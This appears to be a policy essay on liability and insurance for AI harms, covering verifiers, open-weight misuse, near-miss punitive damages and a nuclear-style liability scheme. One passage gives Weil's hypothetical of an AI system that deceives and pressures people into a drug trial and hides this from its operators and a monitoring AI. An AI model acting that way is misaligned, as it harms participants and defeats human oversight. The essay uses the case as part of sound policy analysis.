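Weil objects that developers would pick and pay their own verifiers. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when companies that sold risky bonds paid for the ratings and could try another agency if they disliked the first rating. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check.

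This reply is only partly convincing. US regulators had recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, but the agencies still competed for the business of the companies they rated. A ban on owning shares also does not address fees. If Connecticut licensed five verifiers and four were strict, developers could all go to the fifth. The state could remove much of the temptation to be lenient by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a charge on developers.

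An insurer could also choose the verifier. AIUC already insures only companies that meet its own standard, which outside testers check every quarter. AIUC has a reason to keep the tests rigorous because it pays the claims that result if the standard is too lenient. CSIS makes a similar argument in defence of verifiers, but the argument is weaker if certification shields companies from lawsuits, since the more lawsuits a certificate blocks, the less the insurer pays for a lenient standard.

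### What insurance can do about open weights

A person who plans to attack a hospital with a downloaded model will not buy liability insurance or apply for a certificate, so insurance can affect the attack only through other people.

| Who buys the policy | What the insurer can check | What this could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes weights | Training and tests before release | Whether and how it publishes |
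| Host that runs the model for others | Identity checks, monitoring and response to warnings | Who can use that host |
| Possible victim | Software updates, backups and logins | How often attacks succeed, and the damage |

Insurers can examine open-weight models more easily than the strongest closed ones. Gallagher Re complains that developers restrict access to some closed models so tightly that insurers cannot judge what those models can do. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's insurer has nothing left to monitor. Certifiers have the same problem. A liability shield would still protect the developer if someone else later removed the safeguards the certifier had checked.

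Yearly policies can also leave developers uninsured for models they have already released. Many liability policies, including Testudo's, pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer publishes a model in 2027 and stops buying cover in 2028, it has no insurance against a lawsuit filed in 2029. A legislature could make developers pay in advance for, say, three years of cover after each release. This would tie up much less money than a bond of the same size, but the insurer could not raise the price or demand new precautions after the weights were released.

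Hosts are easier to influence because they can still close accounts. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so a host that wants their business has a reason to buy cover and meet the insurer's conditions. A host that caters to criminals can do without insurance, because those customers don't require it.

Insurance for possible victims may be more useful against open-weight misuse than insurance for developers. A hospital's cyber policy can cover its own losses whoever attacked it and whatever model they used, so its payout does not depend on finding someone to sue. The insurer can also require prompt updates and secure logins, and ordinary precautions like these would have prevented nearly all the recent attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen. But the hospital pays the premium for a risk other people create, and the insurer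 may check its defences only with a questionnaire. Some cyber policies also exclude state-backed attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure.

Small businesses may need this help most. William Altman of the risk-modelling company CyberCube points out that ransomware gangs used to have to pay a team of people, which limited which victims were worth attacking. If AI agents do the work for a few dollars, gangs can profit from attacking a dentist's surgery or a village shop. An insurer could give such a business automatic updates and tested backups with its policy, which would probably protect it better than a discount based on a form.

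## What can be done about harms too large for anyone to pay?

Insurance can help a hospital or a village shop recover from an attack, but it can do little about one that kills a million people. Weil uses that figure in Noema to show where ordinary liability stops working. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Once damages exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

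Suppose a developer has $48 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance, and its new model creates a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer and its insurer can pay at most $50 billion between them, so their expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that halved either the chance of the catastrophe or the damage it did would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Halving the chance would save the developer and insurer $50 million, but halving the damage would save them nothing, because they would still lose the full $50 billion in a $500 billion catastrophe. This is an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind.

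### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which defendants pay on top of compensation, normally as punishment for outrageous conduct.

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. Multiplying the two gives $2 billion in punitive damages, so each victim receives $20 million on top of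 the $100,000.

The example is about an AI system that misbehaves on its own, but courts could treat misuse the same way. If a criminal used a model to shut down one town's water supply, and the same method would have worked on hundreds of towns, the developer could owe punitive damages for the larger attack that didn't happen.

The scheme depends on a near miss happening before the catastrophe. In the example, the developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong. If the chance of that was 10%, the developer expected to pay only $200 million in punitive damages when it deployed the system. But according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. To achieve that, the award would have to be $20 billion. If the chance of a near miss was 1%, it would have to be $200 billion,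 which the developer with $48 billion could not pay. Weil concedes that the approach works badly when warning incidents are unlikely. Cyberattacks probably produce many such incidents, but biological attacks may not, because a failed attempt to make a weapon might injure nobody and so leave nobody able to sue.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If one jury put the risk at 0.02% and another at 2%, their awards would be $200 million and $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulators, who have to guess earlier and with less evidence. But a regulator can apply one estimate to every developer, whereas separate juries may award very different amounts for the same risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable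 Risks from AI*, expects awards to be so unpredictable that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, though Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. They could not remove the constitutional limits on the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200, and reducing it to nine would make the punitive award $90 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires.

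There are exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court allowed an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit and may consider only potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion represents potential harm to people other than the plaintiff. A legislature could turn the award into a penalty owed to the government, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

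Finally, developers might prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a filter stops clumsy criminals, who cause the near misses, but not the few experts who could cause a catastrophe. If it cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, it saves the developer $180 million a year in expected punitive damages, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes that awards depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A small harm would bring a large award only if the precautions that prevent it also tend to prevent the catastrophe. This correction is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate that correlation as well as the risk of catastrophe.

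### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only about $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited liability for an accident to the combined amount, about $560 million.

The current version works differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Reactor owners must bear all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe.

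| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Not fixed |

For the last layer, the act commits Congress only to consider further relief, not to provide government money, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this layer as the government's. Money from the second layer could also be slow to arrive. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

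The scheme has paid victims promptly in the one serious test so far. During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. But the Fukushima disaster has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion, and the American cap for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

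### What nuclear insurers did for safety

Insurers seem to have judged the risk of reactor accidents better than the government did. In the early 1970s they charged about $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover in the highest layer they sold. If 58% of the premium was available for claims, they would break even at one accident in about 1,700 years of running a reactor. Wood used this method in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* to estimate the risk of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, which had led to $25 million in settlements by the time Wood wrote. Premiums implied one such accident in about 1,060 reactor-years, while the government's main safety study implied one in 33,000. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 reactor-years.

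One accident is limited evidence for the insurers' estimates, and premiums can be high for other reasons, such as weak competition. But Trout cites a later study of accident records that also supported those estimates. Neither comparison shows that insurers can price the risk of a true catastrophe, because they refused to cover one.

Insurers also inspect reactors and adjust premiums based on what they find. These adjustments correlate with other measures of safety, and Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, reports further evidence that premiums are linked to safety. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that they made any plant safer. The financial incentive was also small. In 1987 the average premium was about $800,000, and insurers could cut it by 20% or raise it by 30%. The safest plant therefore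 paid about $400,000 a year less than the most dangerous, while a single new safety system could cost several million dollars.

The industry pool gives owners even less reason to take care, because they all pay the same share whatever the condition of their reactors. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how soon owners would install a safety system if regulators required it without setting a deadline. With equal payments of up to $65 million, a typical owner would wait 3.6 years. If installing the system cut that owner's share by 30%, the wait would fall to under 1.7 years. These are model predictions, but they fit the Michigan fuel-tank evidence that risk-based prices work better than flat ones.

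Pressure from other reactor owners may have mattered more than premiums. To join the industry's mutual insurer, companies must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Reactors also operate under strict government rules, and nobody seems to have measured how much of their safety record is due to insurers.

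### A nuclear scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying much of this model to developers of the most advanced AI. They alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

Trout argues that the companies that win the AI race are likely to be the ones that most underestimate AI's dangers, and that a yearly premium makes those dangers harder to ignore. Making only one party liable reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their limited capacity. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout thinks it reduces safety only slightly, because liability far above $200 billion would probably not make a developer any more careful.

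Weil objects that a cap passes the worst risks to the public. In Weil's view, Price-Anderson makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but they have no rules that would do the same for very capable AI, so Weil wants developers to face the full cost of a catastrophe.

The effect of a cap depends on its size. Without one, the developer with $50 billion in assets and insurance would expect to pay $100 million for its 0.2% risk. A $16 billion cap would reduce that to $32 million, so Weil's objection is a serious one at that level. A $200 billion cap would leave it at $100 million, because the developer could never have paid more than $50 billion anyway. Trout's cap therefore removes very little deterrence, but it adds none. Only compulsory insurance could add any, and insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million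 dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of that amount each year. They would probably not sell cover much above $500 million. The $2 billion of cover that Trout's later work suggests would be 1% of a $200 billion cap.

Trout's other proposal deals with this gap by making the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the expected harm, and the government would take on the liability. For a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $2 billion. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would not depend on a near miss. The old nuclear scheme also included government fees, but they depended only on a plant's power output, so owners could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

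To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them according to a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. The formula rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy if most of the others are honest. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The method may draw out what experts really believe, but the fees would depend heavily on a survey that cannot correct an error most of the experts share.

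### Compensation funds and state backstops

Victims of a catastrophe need money quickly, whether or not anyone was careless. Tran describes how international organisations set up no-fault funds for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines. The funds reached people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, and let manufacturers supply vaccines without first preparing for lawsuits in every country.

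A similar fund for victims of AI misuse would quickly run out of money in a catastrophe. Collecting $2 billion a year, it would need 500 years to reach $1 trillion, ignoring interest. Under the Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of Western Europe, private insurance, the country concerned and the member states together must provide at least €1.5 billion, a small fraction of the cost of Fukushima. Catastrophe bonds could add some private money, but only a government could borrow enough for the largest losses. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

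Governments can also support insurers instead of paying victims directly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and shares large losses with them.

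Under the terms Congress set in 2019, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. The government charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on policyholders.

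The programme keeps insurance available, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent attacks. It also might not cover AI misuse, because officials must first certify that an attack was terrorism, which requires that the attacker wanted to coerce the public or influence the government. Officials could hardly establish that motive if they had not identified the attacker.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government could require better security, more transparency or a share of premiums in return for backing AI insurers. Without such terms, as Tran warns, the public would pay for the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds the case for public money weaker for AI than for vaccines, because commercial companies lead AI development and its public benefits are less clear. The case is strongest where the government itself develops or deploys the system. The weakness of the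 case elsewhere is a good reason not to subsidise developers, but less of a reason to leave victims without help, because a government could pay victims and still charge developers for the risk.

### What could change before a release

If an anonymous person causes a catastrophe with a model whose weights are already public, a fund might help the victims, but any deterrence must influence the developer's decisions before release.

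| Approach | What victims of the catastrophe get | What could influence the developer before release |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss punitive damages | Nothing, because the money went to earlier victims | Fear of a large award after a smaller attack |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Money up to the cap, if someone can pay it | The premium and the insurer's conditions |
| Fund with a flat levy | A share of what the fund holds | Nothing, unless the levy makes the model unprofitable |
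| State reinsurance | Faster payment from insurers, up to a limit | Only the conditions the government sets |
| Government indemnity with a risk-based fee | Whatever the government has promised | The fee, if it depends on how the developer releases the model |

Near-miss damages would work more slowly on open models than on closed ones. After a $2 billion award, the developer of a closed model could repair it or switch it off before anything worse happened, but the developer of an open model could only be more careful with the next one, while the first remained available to attackers. The threat of damages could still persuade a developer to withhold a model's weights, or to run the model on its own servers for a year and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to release them. But victims of the smaller attack would have to prove which model the attacker used, and the threat would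 do little to deter a developer that expects them to fail.

An insurer of open models would have only one chance to demand precautions, just before release, whereas a nuclear insurer can inspect the same reactor every year.

Channelling all liability to the developer could also be a mistake for open models. Reactor owners are liable even for sabotage, which makes sense because they control the site and can guard it. Trout defends exclusive liability on similar grounds, arguing that developers can prevent AI disasters most cheaply, especially when systems act with little human direction. But once the weights are public, a host that can close an attacker's account may be better placed to prevent a disaster than the developer. If only developers were liable for catastrophes, hosts would have less reason to watch for the customers most likely to cause one.

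A fee could change the decision to publish, but Trout's version would need adjusting because it depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used for training. Two similar models might incur the same fee even if only one developer published the weights. The survey could cover each kind of release separately. If experts thought that publishing raised the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer would pay another $1 billion to publish. Few developers would pay that for a model they planned to give away, so the fee would often amount to a ban, and the experts' estimate would need to be good enough to justify one. If equally dangerous models were already public, the extra risk and the extra fee should both be much smaller.

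A government that offered to cover developers' largest losses could attach similar conditions, such as an independent test before publication. Developers would accept these conditions only if they expected to face liability without the cover. A developer in a country where victims cannot sue would have no reason to accept them, and attackers anywhere could download its model.
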